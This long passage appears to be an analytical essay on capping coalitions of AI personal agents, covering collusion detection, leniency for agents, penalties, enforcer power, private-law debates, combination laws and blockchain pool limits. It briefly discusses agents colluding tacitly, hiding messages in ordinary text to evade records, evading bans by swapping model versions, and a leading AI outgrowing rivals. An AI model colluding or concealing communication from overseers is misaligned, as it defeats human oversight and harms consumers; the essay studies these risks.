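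An auditor doesn't know how much a shopper wants something. Suppose an agent turns down a dozen eggs at $4. If its household values them at $6, the agent gave up $2 of benefit, which might suggest a boycott. If the household values them at less than $4, the refusal was sensible. A household's accounts don't show how much it values eggs, so this kind of audit is much better suited to agents that sell.

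Iacobucci suggests that regulators could eventually use AI to estimate competitive prices and fine companies that exceed them. This would amount to price regulation, and Iacobucci doubts that governments could do it well with the tools available in 2024.

### Records and replays

Idowu and colleagues recommend that platforms record agents' messages to each other, their actions (such as bids and prices) and whatever they write to or read from memory. Investigators could then replay a negotiation with some of the messages removed, which is impossible with a meeting between executives. If the landlords' agents still raise the rent by 4%, the messages probably made no difference. The test requires the original model version and instructions, so providers would have to keep both.

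Agents might also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so a complete record of their words might not reveal everything they communicated. The CMA says it is monitoring this possibility.

An investigator who finds a harmful pattern still has to decide who caused it. Idowu and colleagues point out that it is very difficult to trace a collusive result to a particular agent, part of a model or training choice. Replays might also help with this, since an investigator can replace one agent at a time and see when the pattern disappears.

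### Would an agent confess?

Authorities usually learn about cartels from people inside them. Leniency programmes promise immunity to the first member that confesses, so each member worries that another will confess first. In 2016, the European Commission fined truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for a long-running price cartel. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Chassang and Kawai write that leniency is the leading source of cartel evidence that US authorities can use in court.

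Britain's Competition and Markets Authority now offers leniency to companies that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. It also offers a reward of up to £250,000 to anyone who reports a cartel.

Idowu and colleagues discuss how a platform could extend this to the agents themselves. The first agent to abandon a collusive pattern and hand over its records would escape punishment, and other agents could earn rewards for spotting suspicious behaviour. Idowu and colleagues also describe a scheme by Banerjee (2023) that doesn't require a confession. A platform guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but pays only if the other sellers retaliate by cutting theirs. Retaliation then can't hurt the first seller, so every seller wants to be first. Prices should fall to the competitive level without the platform paying anything.

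This should work even for tacit collusion, because a seller only has to cut its price and doesn't need to know that it was part of a cartel. Ordinary leniency depends on that knowledge, but an agent that learned to overcharge by trial and error has no agreement to reveal, and its principal may not know that anything happened. Agents could also abuse rewards by accusing innocent competitors, or by taking turns at colluding and confessing.

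Confession is also less of a race when the agents are copies of the same model. If ten sellers use such copies, their agents will probably all confess or all stay silent. If all ten confess within a second, immunity for the first to confess would mostly depend on internet speed. Agents that can make joint commitments could also put up deposits that they lose if they report the others.

If one provider coordinates everyone's agents, no other company is involved that could report the collusion first. The households or landlords who use the agents may not know that coordination took place, and the provider has no reason to report itself as long as nobody outside it knows. Its employees do know, however, and a £250,000 reward might persuade one of them to report it.

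### Penalties for something that can be copied

Nobody knows how many cartels escape detection, because undetected cartels produce no cases to count. If the chance of getting caught is 15%, the deterrence condition given by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues requires a fine of more than 1/0.15 times the illegal gain. For a gain of £1 million, the fine would have to exceed about £6.7 million.

British law may not allow a fine that large. According to the CMA, the maximum is 10% of a company's annual turnover. A company with a turnover of £100 million can be fined at most £10 million, so at a 15% chance of detection its expected fine is at most £1.5 million. If it expects to gain more than that from colluding, fines alone won't deter it, although its directors might still fear disqualification or prison. If agents' records raised the chance of detection to 50%, the same fine would deter collusion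 that was expected to gain the company less than £5 million.

A cartel that lasts an hour and gains £1,000 calls for a fine of about £6,700, which probably wouldn't cover the cost of investigating it. An authority would have to group thousands of such deals into one case, and to do that it would need to know that the same people were behind them.

Agents are difficult to punish because anyone can copy, alter or restart them. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer who replaces a banned "Model A" with a "Model A.1" that differs by 1% and has a clean record. Nobody has agreed on how much an agent must change to count as a new one. A registry that ties each agent to a verified owner would let authorities punish the owner instead.

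Penalties can reduce collusion by the agent itself if they are part of its training. Idowu and colleagues report that Chica and colleagues (2024) penalized Q-learning programs for pricing above the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero when the penalty was large. But a company that profits from its program's collusion has no reason to train it this way, and could replace a program trained with the penalty with one trained without it.

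Fines therefore have to fall on a person or company with something to lose. For sellers' agents, this is usually the business that uses them. For households' agents, it should probably be the provider, because it can change every copy of its agent at once and a household may not know what its agent agreed to. Idowu and colleagues worry that punishing organisations for behaviour they never programmed would be unfair. That is a good reason to give a provider time to correct a problem the first time, but a weaker reason to spare it a fine if it learns of the problem and does nothing.

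### Which coalitions would investigators find?

Buyers' coalitions are usually easy to detect because they have to reveal themselves to sellers. The 10,000 residents can't get their price from the factory without telling it that they are bargaining together, and a supermarket chain will notice if a million households stop shopping there. It may be harder to identify the members, and the coalition may well be lawful. Coalitions that compete for scarce things are an exception, since a group of agents can share out every evening slot at the tennis courts without telling anyone else.

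Coalitions that depend on one provider are also fairly easy to find if authorities count the separate decision-makers. Xu and colleagues recommend this over trying to prove conspiracy from bidding data. In the Ethereum auctions, 40 bidding names belonged to 23 operators. Grouping the names by operator raised the HHI, an index of market concentration, to about three and a half times its original value, and also grouping bidders that behaved alike raised it to more than four times that value. Counting can't show that anyone broke the law, and bidders that behave alike may still be independent. But enforcing a limit on the share of trade that one provider directs would require only the count.

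Sellers' cartels have more reason to hide. Investigators are most likely to detect those that bid repeatedly in auctions with published results, at least until the members learn to pass the screens. If sellers' agents keep prices high just by watching each other, an audit could show that they charge too much, provided the regulator knows their costs. But current law usually wouldn't treat this as an illegal agreement.

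A single private deal between agents from different providers would be the hardest to find. If Maria's and Tom's agents agree to hold their rates for one translation job and never deal with each other again, there is no pattern for a screen to detect and too little data for an audit. The client sees only two expensive quotes, and nobody has a reason to open the two separate logs that contain the evidence.

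## Does enforcing a cap require the central power it is meant to prevent?

Detecting an unlawful coalition doesn't stop it. Somebody also has to make its members give way, and a coalition large enough to break the cap may be strong enough to refuse. This suggests an argument against having a cap at all:

1. A cap works only if someone can defeat a coalition that breaks it.
2. Only a party stronger than the coalition can defeat it.
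3. A coalition that breaks the cap is already stronger than the cap allows.
4. So the enforcer must be stronger than the cap allows, and people will need protection from the enforcer instead.

Enforcing a cap requires an enforcer stronger than every coalition only if power is a single quantity and the stronger side always wins. A competition authority, for example, can fine a supermarket chain that has many times its budget and staff, because others help enforce its decisions. Courts uphold the fine, bailiffs stand ready to collect it, and most managers pay without waiting for them. Any of these people can refuse to help if the authority demands something outrageous.

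This mostly moves the objection from the authority to the state behind it. In most rich countries the government spends more than a third of national income and commands the army, so it already exceeds any plausible cap. A cap on agents' coalitions wouldn't create that central power. The more serious worry is that enforcing the cap would make the state more dangerous.

### An enforcer with 10% of the power

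Suppose, for illustration, that a single number measures power and the side with more always wins a conflict. The law caps each coalition at 5% of a country's total power, and the enforcer has 10%.

The enforcer, with 10% of all power, easily defeats one coalition of 5%, but two acting together match it and three defeat it. The other 90% is enough for 18 coalitions at the limit, so the enforcer has to act early, before many of these unite. It doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else combined.

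How early depends on how fast the coalition grows. If it starts at 5% and doubles in every period of length T, then after a time t it has

5 × 2^(t/T) percent

of all power. An enforcer with 10% must act within one doubling, and an enforcer with 40% has three. After about 3.3 doublings, the coalition has half of all power and no enforcer can beat it. An alliance that doubles every year would give the weaker enforcer a year to respond. Agents that double their coalition every minute would give it one minute, and quadrupling its power would gain it only two more.

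Joint commitments could remove even that minute. Suppose 18 coalitions each publish a program that promises to defend the other 17 against the enforcer. Each is within the cap, but an enforcer that attacks one would face 90% of all power. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to read such promises before they took effect, as merger authorities review deals before they close. It can therefore manage with less force only if it has more information, and an enforcer that can read and cancel any promise between agents is dangerous even if it has little force.

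The cap also protects the enforcer from the public. If the enforcer abuses its position, three coalitions of 5% could together remove it, but the law forbids them to join forces, and the enforcer has the tools to catch them if they try. A legislature could exempt coalitions that vote, petition, sue or protest against the government. Coalitions that wanted to evade the cap would then try to pass as political movements, and somebody would have to decide which ones qualified for the exemption.

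An enforcer can defeat some coalitions more easily than their size suggests. If one provider organises a boycott by a million households, the enforcer only has to make the provider change a setting. If members are free to leave, the enforcer can offer them better terms one at a time. Neither method works against agents that have irrevocably merged, so it makes more sense to prevent such mergers than to undo them.

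### Could private firms do the enforcing?

The closest existing debate is about a more radical proposal by some libertarians to replace the police and courts with competing firms. Critics reply that the firms would turn into a government.

David Friedman (1973), in *The Machinery of Freedom*, describes how such a system might settle a theft. A customer's camera records Joe Bock carrying off the customer's television. The customer's protection agency demands it back, but Joe's own agency has promised to defend him. A fight would cost both agencies far more than the television is worth, and they would have to raise their fees and would lose clients to a competitor. So they go to an arbitrator and accept the verdict. Established agencies would choose their arbitrators in advance, and personal agents could do the same for disputes between their principals.

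The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that this competition wouldn't last (*Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, 1974, summarised in Essential Scholars, 2023). If the agencies fight often, one eventually wins, or they merge to avoid more fighting. If they usually agree, they merge for efficiency. Either way, each territory ends up with one dominant agency.

In the next step, as Powell and Stringham (2009) describe it in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, the dominant agency outlaws competitors whose methods might endanger its clients, and compensates those competitors by protecting them too. It now protects everyone in the territory and has a monopoly on force, which makes it a minimal state. Nobody planned this, and in Nozick's view nobody's rights were violated. The argument is unwelcome to anyone who would give up a cap to avoid a powerful enforcer, because such an enforcer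 might emerge anyway.

Friedman had considered a related danger, that the agencies would join forces and set themselves up as a government. He thought a conspiracy might be practical if only two or three agencies covered the whole United States, but that if there were 10,000, the customers of any group that tried it would hire someone else to protect them. He guessed the number would be closer to 10,000, because police forces that serve a million people already seem inefficiently large.

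That guess does not fit AI agents well. A police force needs officers near the people it protects, but a provider of personal agents can serve 100 million users from a few data centres. Three companies already dominate the global market for AI agents. If such companies also enforced the rules among agents, the situation would be much closer to Friedman's dangerous case than to his safe one.

### Can agencies cooperate without forming a cartel?

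The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that even a large number of protection agencies could collude, because protection is a network industry, in which competitors have to cooperate to sell anything. Shoppers don't care whether their supermarket gets along with other supermarkets, but a protection agency is useless if other agencies ignore its decisions. The agencies therefore form a network that settles disputes and punishes anyone who rejects its rulings.

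Cartels usually break down because a member cheats or a newcomer undercuts them. Cowen's network of agencies could exclude both, using the methods it already uses against outlaws. The agencies must cooperate to avoid fighting, and the same ability to cooperate lets them collude, divide up the territory and collect taxes.

In *Law as a Private Good* (1994), Friedman replied that the agencies don't need a network. In Powell and Stringham's summary, each pair of agencies can sign its own contract, as grocery stores do with their suppliers, and a contract between two firms doesn't help the whole industry collude. With 10,000 agencies, this would take up to 50 million contracts. That would be impractical for human lawyers, but AI agents could write and update the contracts cheaply. This strengthens Friedman's case, unless all the agents use one company's standard contract and let that company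 interpret it.

Friedman also expected outlaw agencies to lose their customers without any organised punishment. Cowen doubted this in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* (1994), because an agency could attract plenty of criminals by promising never to hand them over for trial. The other agencies would have to threaten it with force or cut off all relations with it, and they could use the same measures against a firm that broke a price agreement.

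Cowen wasn't reassured by large numbers either, because the many police forces and local governments that already exist still act together. The relevant number is how many bodies can make a final decision. By that standard, a million personal agents that depend on one payment system or one identity registry have a single arbiter, whichever companies built them. Friedman ended his chapter with "guarded optimism", and Cowen ended his rejoinder with "guarded pessimism".

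The economist Bryan Caplan had circulated another answer the year before, in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993). He quotes Cowen's claim that "if punishing potential competitors is too costly, punishing outlaws is too costly", which he thinks confuses two kinds of boycott. Suppose an agency gains $20 when it deals with an honest competitor and loses $50 when it deals with a dishonest one. It will avoid the dishonest one without any pressure from the network. But if the network tells it to boycott an honest newcomer that charges too little, it gives up $20 each time it obeys, so it will be tempted to cheat.

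*Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (Caplan and Stringham, 2003) distinguishes arrangements that enforce themselves from those that need an enforcer. In nineteenth-century America, banks formed clearinghouses that successfully checked whether their members were solvent but never managed to make them fix interest rates. Credit card companies likewise share a payment system but still compete on service.

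Caplan adds that some networks have much more power over their members than others. Visa can badly hurt a bank by expelling it, because a bank cannot easily launch its own card. An economist who leaves the American Economic Association loses little. Caplan expected protection agencies to be like the economists, with little to lose by leaving a network. Most crime is local, so an agency would seldom deal with distant competitors. Each case is different, so a central system would save little. The agencies could also earn money from guards and patrols, and would take most of their rules from existing custom.

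Personal agents look more like the banks in Visa's network. They may deal with thousands of strangers' agents a day, mostly in small and similar transactions, through protocols and registries that someone has to design and run. An agent that loses access to these can do very little for its principal. By Caplan's criteria, Cowen's worry is therefore more serious for personal agents than for the protection agencies that prompted it.

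Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accept that fixing prices takes more organisation than settling disputes. But to settle disputes, the network must already decide who belongs, who judges, which rules apply and when to expel a member. A network that can do all this can also refuse to arbitrate with newcomers.

Suppose an established agency called Able has a dispute with a newcomer called Young Guns. Able would usually gain by undercutting the other members of a price cartel, but it might lose by giving in to Young Guns, because its own customers may leave for an agency that refuses to give in. The network of established agencies can also threaten to expel Able, or can share its costs if the dispute turns violent. Its members can stop hiring any arbitrator who works for outsiders, which is much easier to monitor than secret price cuts. Shutting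 out newcomers may therefore need much less enforcement than fixing prices, although both protect the existing members.

A network can also use the threat of expulsion to change a member's rules. In Cowen and Sutter's example, one agency lets its customers use drugs while the others forbid it. If two-thirds of the members can vote to expel another, they can make the tolerant agency ban drugs too. A network of personal agents could similarly require every provider to join its boycotts.

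Cowen and Sutter's best real example is American college sport. Universities formed the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) in the early 1900s to make football less violent. The body that enforced these rules could also adopt others, and from 1952 it punished colleges that paid their players. A competing association made little difference. The restrictions loosened only after athletes sued under antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the NCAA in 2021, and a settlement approved in 2025 lets colleges pay athletes directly.

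Tomašev and colleagues propose reputation systems that would quickly block an agent that breaches trust, revoke its credentials and freeze the assets it deposited as a guarantee. These safeguards carry the same risk, because whoever runs them could use them against an honest agent that undercuts the others.

### Private law with a public antitrust enforcer

In *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson suggested a compromise in which private firms would write and enforce most law, while a central government would stop them from colluding and defend the country against invasion. Hanson agreed with Friedman that outlaws would probably lose customers, and with Caplan that the network might be weak. But the possible harm from collusion seemed so large, and the benefits of fully private law so uncertain, that even a small risk would put most people off.

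A cap on agents' coalitions would closely resemble Hanson's plan, with free bargaining below the limit and a public enforcer above it. Hanson accepts that the enforcer will be stronger than everyone else, since a government that can repel a foreign army can also defeat a group of protection agencies. He relies on public opinion to keep the government to its two jobs, because voters who thought it should do nothing else would object if they saw it do more.

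Public opinion can't keep a government limited if it always comes to favour more government. Hanson replies that private law would then fail too, since customers would ask their agencies to behave like governments. Leeson and Stringham, in a 2005 article that Powell and Stringham describe, similarly defend anarchy by arguing that if people's beliefs can keep a government limited, they can also keep private agencies from becoming one. But the second task is harder, because voters who want to limit a government have one body to watch, whereas people under anarchy would have to watch every possible alliance.

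People notice soldiers in the street or a new tax on their payslip, but they are less likely to notice that an official has searched the promises between their agents, or has quietly stopped one group from forming while letting another grow. Public opinion would therefore be a much weaker check on this kind of enforcement unless someone outside the government could inspect the records.

Economists also disagree about how badly an unchecked enforcer would behave. Powell and Stringham compare two models. In McGuire and Olson's 1996 model, a ruler with a secure monopoly on theft takes less than competing bandits would, because people who keep some of what they produce will produce more for the ruler to take later. In Moselle and Polak's 2001 model, the ruler suppresses banditry, which leaves people with no better alternative to paying tax, and then raises the tax so far that they may end up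 worse off than under anarchy. For personal agents, this suggests protecting people's ability to do without an agent, because an enforcer can demand more from people who have no alternative.

### A strong state bound by rules

The German ordoliberals tried to make an enforcer strong without giving it discretion. Their school formed in the 1930s at the University of Freiburg around the economist Walter Eucken and the lawyer Franz Böhm. Germany's highest civil court had ruled in 1897 that cartel agreements were enforceable, and by the 1920s the country had more than 2,000 cartels. Böhm had worked on cartels as an official in the economics ministry.

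Eucken thought the German state of those years was weak even though it intervened everywhere, because interest groups decided how it intervened. He wanted a state strong enough to break up powerful economic groups, but bound by general rules and forbidden to direct what companies produced or charged. A monopoly office answerable only to the law would enforce competition and make any unavoidable monopoly behave as though it had competitors. Böhm considered competition the best means ever found of taking power away from people.

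For agents, this means the enforcer could defeat any coalition that broke the cap but could not choose which ones to pursue. The American limit on bank mergers comes close to this arrangement, because regulators can't waive it for a bank that lobbies them well. They therefore have much less opportunity to trade favors than officials who judge each case on its merits.

Exceptions, like the one for failing banks, can bring that discretion back. German industry lobbied for years against the competition law that parliament passed in 1957, and won many exemptions. The law had no merger control until 1973. The economics minister can still overrule the Federal Cartel Office in the public interest. In 2002, the ministry allowed the energy company E.ON to take over the gas importer Ruhrgas after the office had blocked the deal.

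Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the body meant to regulate it. George Stigler, whose 1971 article made the idea famous, argued that small groups with a lot at stake usually defeat large groups whose members each have little to lose. Suppose an enforcer could let one provider exceed the cap, which would earn the provider $500 million and cost ten million households $60 each, or $600 million in total. The provider would be willing to spend $100 million on lawyers and lobbyists to get the exemption, but few households would spend an evening opposing it to save $60.

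Personal agents might correct this imbalance by lobbying together for all ten million households. Such a coalition would far exceed most caps, which is another reason to exempt political activity from them.

Strict rules also have a drawback that Eucken didn't face, because agents can adjust to a published threshold within seconds. The hidden monitoring triggers that Tomašev and colleagues prefer would make evasion harder, but the public couldn't tell whether officials applied them fairly. A legislature could reduce this problem by having a court review the triggers afterwards.

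### When governments banned combinations

Governments have banned coalitions of ordinary people before. In the spring of 1791, carpenters in Paris organised to demand higher wages. On 14 June, the National Assembly passed the Le Chapelier law, which forbade people in the same trade to elect officers, keep registers or make rules about their supposed common interests. Its sponsor, Isaac Le Chapelier, argued that nothing should stand between each individual's interest and the nation's.

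The law covered employers as well as workers, but later legislation was harsher on workers. Under the penal code of 1810, employers who combined to push wages down unfairly faced a fine and up to a month in prison. Workers who combined faced up to three months, and their leaders two to five years. From 1803, workers also had to carry a booklet that recorded their employment, and the police could treat a travelling worker without one as a vagrant. France legalised strikes in 1864 and trade unions in 1884.

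Britain's Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 were similarly lopsided. Two magistrates, without a jury, could jail workers for up to three months for combining to raise wages or shorten hours. The 1800 act also banned combinations of employers, but the penalty was a £20 fine. The historians Sidney and Beatrice Webb later found no recorded case of an employer being punished.

The acts didn't work very well either. The historian Dorothy George concluded that prosecutors used them less often than people had assumed and relied more on older laws. Many unions survived by presenting themselves as friendly societies, which paid members' sickness and funeral costs. Parliament repealed the acts in 1824 and restored some restrictions a year later, after a wave of strikes. Unequal enforcement, then, doesn't require an all-powerful enforcer, since a few sympathetic magistrates were enough to produce it.

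Adam Smith had explained in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) why such laws fall unevenly. Employers were few, so they could combine easily and quietly. Many could also live for a year or two on their savings, while many workers couldn't last a week without wages. Workers therefore had to act quickly and loudly, which brought in the magistrates. Smith added that when Parliament tried to settle disputes between employers and workers, it always took its advice from the employers.

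American cartel law followed the same pattern at first. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 largely because of public anger at industrial trusts. In 1908, the Supreme Court applied it to a hatters' union that had organised a boycott, and the union's members became personally liable for triple damages.

A cap on coalitions of agents could easily repeat this. A supermarket chain with 30% of a country's grocery sales can charge the same price in every shop without an agreement because it is one company, but its million customers would need an agreement to refuse that price together. A law that counted only agreements would therefore restrict the customers and not the chain. To treat both equally, the cap would also have to count everything under one owner's control as a coalition, and many existing companies would then exceed it.

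Smith also distrusted registers. He thought no law consistent with liberty could stop people in the same trade from meeting, but governments shouldn't make it easier. A public register of everyone in a trade makes it easier by connecting people who might never have heard of each other. An agent directory could have the same effect if agents can search it, so the tool officials need to enforce the cap might also help coalitions form.

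### Who would control the enforcer of an agent economy?

*Distributional AGI Safety* concedes much of the objection. Tomašev and colleagues write that their safeguards need some centralised infrastructure, but that too much centralisation would create a new weakness. Powerful people or a group of agents might capture the infrastructure, and could then switch off the safeguards, work around them or use them as weapons. The paper calls for ways to keep the "governors" accountable and incorruptible, but doesn't describe any that would be sure to work.

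It does propose several independent bodies of trained overseers, and adds that human overseers will need protection from manipulation and information overload. Having several bodies makes bribery harder, because a briber has to win over more people. It offers less protection if all the overseers rely on the same AI tools to monitor the agents, since anyone who corrupts the tools can mislead every overseer at once.

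Krier accepts that agents can't replace the state. If a delivery company's agent promises a fee for driving down a street and the company then refuses to pay, a court has to enforce the promise. Krier wants the state to give up central planning and become a "framework guarantor", which would define property rights, enforce contracts and forbid dangers that nobody should be able to buy, such as engineered pandemics.

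Krier also takes up a problem that the economist Daron Acemoglu has written about. People with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody above them can enforce the promise. Krier's answer is partly to make abuse easier to notice. If agents publicly record what things are worth, officials will find it harder to seize or sell them quietly. AI systems could also audit public spending and watch regulators for signs of capture. But somebody still has to act on the abuse an audit reveals, and the government may control the auditing software.

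Krier expects the state to become gradually automated, which could remove a safeguard that Friedman describes in *The Machinery of Freedom*. Friedman argues that armies and police forces don't take over because the restraints on them are "interior to the men with guns". A ruler who wants to misuse a human police force has to find officers who will go along with it. If the enforcers were AI agents, the ruler might need only the password, unless developers had trained the agents to refuse unlawful orders and the ruler couldn't retrain them.

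*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that personal agents are unlikely to protect people from large organisations. Gradual disempowerment is the worry that people will slowly lose influence as AI takes over the work that institutions now need them for. For the sake of argument, the post assumes that individuals have 60% of the world's influence, and corporations and states 20% each. If everyone gets a personal agent, corporations and states will get agents too, and will probably pay for better ones. A person who sues a large company today can hope to outthink its lawyers, but a cheap AI model would have less chance of outthinking the most expensive one.

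The post adds that a corporation's agents can share information and pursue one goal, while individuals' agents serve people who want different things. One commenter replied that agents whose principals share values could still coordinate much better than human negotiators do. A cap would limit that coordination. If each coalition of individuals could hold at most 5% of all influence, the individuals' 60% would be split among at least 12 groups, and a state with 20% would be four times as strong as any of them. Corporations would have the same advantage if they acted together and the cap didn't apply to them.

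The post concludes that personal agents need support from something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. Another commenter suggested that the government could give every citizen an equally powerful AI representative and have all the representatives debate in a parliament. That would remove the advantage rich people get from better agents. But whoever ran the parliament's computers could change how every representative voted.

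## Could coalitions be limited without a single enforcer?

Coalitions of agents could partly limit each other without a single enforcer. Rivals might unite against any coalition that grows too large, or shared software might make large coalitions unprofitable. Many plaintiffs and regulators might share enforcement, or agents might refuse to make forbidden commitments. Blockchain networks have tried some limits of this kind, with mixed results. Most of these still depend on a common authority at some point.

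### Rivals that unite against the largest

Political scientists call it a "balance of power" when states join forces to stop any one of them from dominating the rest. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, from *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, each state wants as much of some resource as possible, the side with more of it wins any conflict, and nobody enforces agreements. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish system stability, in which no state risks losing its independence, from resource stability, in which the distribution of resources can change only because some economies grow faster than others.

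Suppose three coalitions of agents, A, B and C, hold 40%, 35% and 25% of all resources. Any two can defeat the third. If A and B threaten to divide C's share, B won't let A exceed 50%, because A could then defeat B alone. A can therefore gain at most 10 points. C can save itself by giving A those 10 points in advance, which leaves A with 50%, B with 35% and C with 15%. A is then evenly matched against B and C together, so neither side can defeat the other. B also has no reason to help A attack C, since any further gain for A would put it above half.

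In this model, rivals stop a coalition from passing 50% but may help it reach that share. This limit is far looser than a cap of 5% or 10%. It is also fragile. If A holds 50% and its resources grow by 10% while the others' stay the same, A has 52% and can defeat both.

Small parties may get no protection. If three coalitions have 30% each and a fourth has 10%, any two of the larger ones can win without the fourth, while one of them plus the fourth still loses. The fourth's support never changes the outcome, so the others don't need to preserve it. The hamlet of 200 people without agents is in a similar position. Niou and Ordeshook also consider collective security, in which everyone unites against an aggressor, whoever the victim is. This could protect the hamlet, but only if each coalition expects the others to join in.

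Beren (2026) makes a similar argument about advanced AIs in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*. The leading AI might beat any single rival but lose to several at once. Beren compares this to multiplayer strategy games, where players form alliances against whoever pulls ahead, and the alliances usually settle into two blocs of almost equal strength. The argument fails if the leader improves so fast that its head start becomes overwhelming.

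Suppose one coalition is three months ahead of ten equal rivals, and all of them double their power every six months. The leader is then 1.4 times as strong as any rival, so two rivals together can beat it. If they all double every two weeks, the leader is about 90 times as strong as any rival, so even all ten together can't beat it.

Beren calls the argument highly speculative, and games are weak evidence for it. Players can talk instantly and mostly care about winning, whereas historical empires communicated slowly and often wanted other things. Personal agents would communicate as easily as players do, but a household that wants cheaper groceries may not care which coalition is the largest. Beren also suggests that AIs could escape the stalemate by sharing resources in proportion to their strength, which could be bad for everyone else. For example, if two landlords' coalitions each control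 45% of a town's flats, they might agree not to compete for tenants, and rents would rise.

Balancing also requires the large, fast alliances that a size cap is meant to prevent. If one coalition evades a 5% cap and reaches 20%, at least five coalitions at the cap must combine to outweigh it. If it grows within a minute, they may have only minutes to respond. A legislature could exempt defensive alliances, but as with political movements, somebody would have to decide which ones qualified. The rivals also need reliable figures on each other's size, which might require a common registry.

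### Limits built into a protocol

Blockchain networks give some evidence on how automatic limits work, because their designers worry about concentration too. On Cardano, people who own the currency, ADA, can assign it to a pool that helps run the network, and the pool shares its rewards with them. The protocol stops increasing a pool's reward once the pool reaches a certain size. Leaving aside a small bonus, the rule is

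pool's reward ∝ min(s, 1/k)

where s is the pool's share of all ADA in circulation and k is the number of pools the network aims for. In December 2020, Cardano raised k from 150 to 500, which lowered the limit from about 0.67% to 0.2%. A pool with 0.4% now earns no more than a pool with 0.2%, so each of its members gets half as much and has a good reason to leave. Nobody has to investigate the pool or fine it.

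But the limit applies to each pool, and one operator can run several. An operator with 1% of all ADA can divide it among five pools and lose almost nothing. Many operators did split their pools, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance has run dozens.

Cardano's designers expected this and added a bonus for operators who commit their own ADA, since the same money can't count towards two pools. At Cardano's launch setting, an operator who supplies a tenth of a full pool's money raises that pool's rewards by 3%. If the operator spreads the same money over five full pools, each pool's rewards rise by only 0.6%. A member who would have earned $103 in the single pool now earns $100.60, and losing $2.40 is hardly enough to make most people look for another pool. A larger bonus would discourage splitting more, but it would also favour rich operators.

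A protocol for personal agents could reduce a grocery alliance's discount once the alliance passes a certain size, but the alliance would then have the same reason to split. Preventing that would require a way to identify which alliances belong together, and people would still have to choose the limit and agree on any changes to it. Ruan proposes separating the bodies that write rules for agents, carry out tasks and judge the results. Disputes would still go to a judicial body run by token holders, so the design divides central authority but doesn't remove it.

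### Large pools that promise to stay small

Bitcoin has no limit like Cardano's. Its miners compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared record, and most join pools for steadier income. A pool with more than half of all mining power could block other people's transactions and keep all new coins.

In June 2014, a Bitcoin mining pool called GHash.io reached 51% of the network's mining power, according to Hacking Distributed's *In GHash Bitcoin Trusts* (2014). SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014) notes that the pool had earlier promised to stay below 40%. In July it promised to do all it could to stay below 39.99%, partly by asking miners to leave if it got too close. CoinDesk's *GHash Commits to 40% Hashrate Cap at Bitcoin Mining Summit* reports that GHash.io and CEX.io, its currency-exchange arm, would also manage the committee looking for a permanent solution.

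The pool gave up little at the time by making the second promise, because its share had already fallen to 33%, according to Finance Magnates' *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit*. The limit was also too high to remove the danger. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) notes that a pool with 40% has roughly an even chance of outpacing all the others over six blocks, after which many merchants treat a payment as final.

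GHash.io announced its closure in 2016. By then, every pool that had held more than 40% for any length of time had closed, according to *October 23rd 2016 Mining Pool Statistics* (organofcorti, 2016). Miners may have punished these pools for their size, but there were only three, so other causes are just as plausible.

Mining has since become concentrated again. b10c found that six pools were mining more than 95% of blocks in 2025. Several other pools also seemed to be passing on work from AntPool, a large pool, under their own names. Together with AntPool, they had about 40% of all mining power in 2024, much more than AntPool's official share. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* put AntPool at about 15% in May 2026 and the largest pool, Foundry, at about 31%. These figures go by each pool's name, so they could miss similar arrangements.

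A more promising change leaves the pools large but reduces what they control. In May 2026, seven pools with nearly 75% of mining power joined the working group for Stratum V2, a protocol that lets individual miners choose the transactions in a block. Cryptonewz's *Bitcoin mining pools with 75% of BTC hashrate join open standard* (2026) calls this the biggest move towards decentralised mining in years. Similarly, a provider of personal agents could pool households' orders to get a discount but let each household decide whether to join a boycott.

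A Bitcoin mining pool depends on its members. Princeton CITP's *Bitcoin Mining Now Dominated by One Pool* describes GHash.io as the leader of a coalition that had to keep its miners together to stay in power, but adds that the pool might pay them to stay with money it took from everyone else.

### Lido's vote

Ethereum, another blockchain, relies on people who deposit its currency, Ether, as a guarantee of honest behaviour. Lido pools these deposits for people who don't want to run the necessary computers. By May 2022 it had slightly over 30% of all deposited Ether. Several prominent Ethereum developers wanted Lido to stop growing, because anyone who controls more than a third of deposits can disrupt the network.

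They disagreed about the limit, with proposals from 15% to 33%. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, suggested that any pool with more than 15% should keep raising its fees until enough customers left. This would work like the tax on large buying groups discussed earlier, except that the pool would keep the money. A pool might therefore accept it more willingly, but its customers would pay higher fees because the pool had grown.

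In June 2022, Lido's token holders voted on whether to limit its growth. More than 99% of the votes cast were against a limit, according to The Defiant's *Lido Voters Reject Limiting Growth In Key Move For Eth2*. The result is weak evidence of what ordinary users wanted, because the token holders stood to gain if Lido grew. The 100 largest wallets also held about 95% of the voting tokens, according to Shapovalov's *Should Lido on Ethereum be limited to some fixed % of stake?*, published before the vote.

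They did have a serious argument, though, that limiting Lido could make Ethereum less independent unless the big exchanges accepted the same limit. Customers might otherwise have moved to exchanges such as Coinbase, which governments can pressure more easily. Rocket Pool, a competitor of Lido, did promise to stay below a third, but it was nowhere near that size (Nabben and De Filippi, 2024, *Accountability protocols?*).

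Lido's share has fallen anyway, from 32.5% in May 2022 to 20.7% in June 2026, according to Four Pillars (2026). Its deposits more than doubled, from 4.1 million to 8.6 million Ether, but total deposits more than tripled. Much of the growth came from institutions that prefer to deposit directly or use specialised providers. Even without a limit on Lido, exchanges also gained customers, as Lido acknowledged in The Block's *Lido revenue dropped 23% last year as users withdrew funds*.

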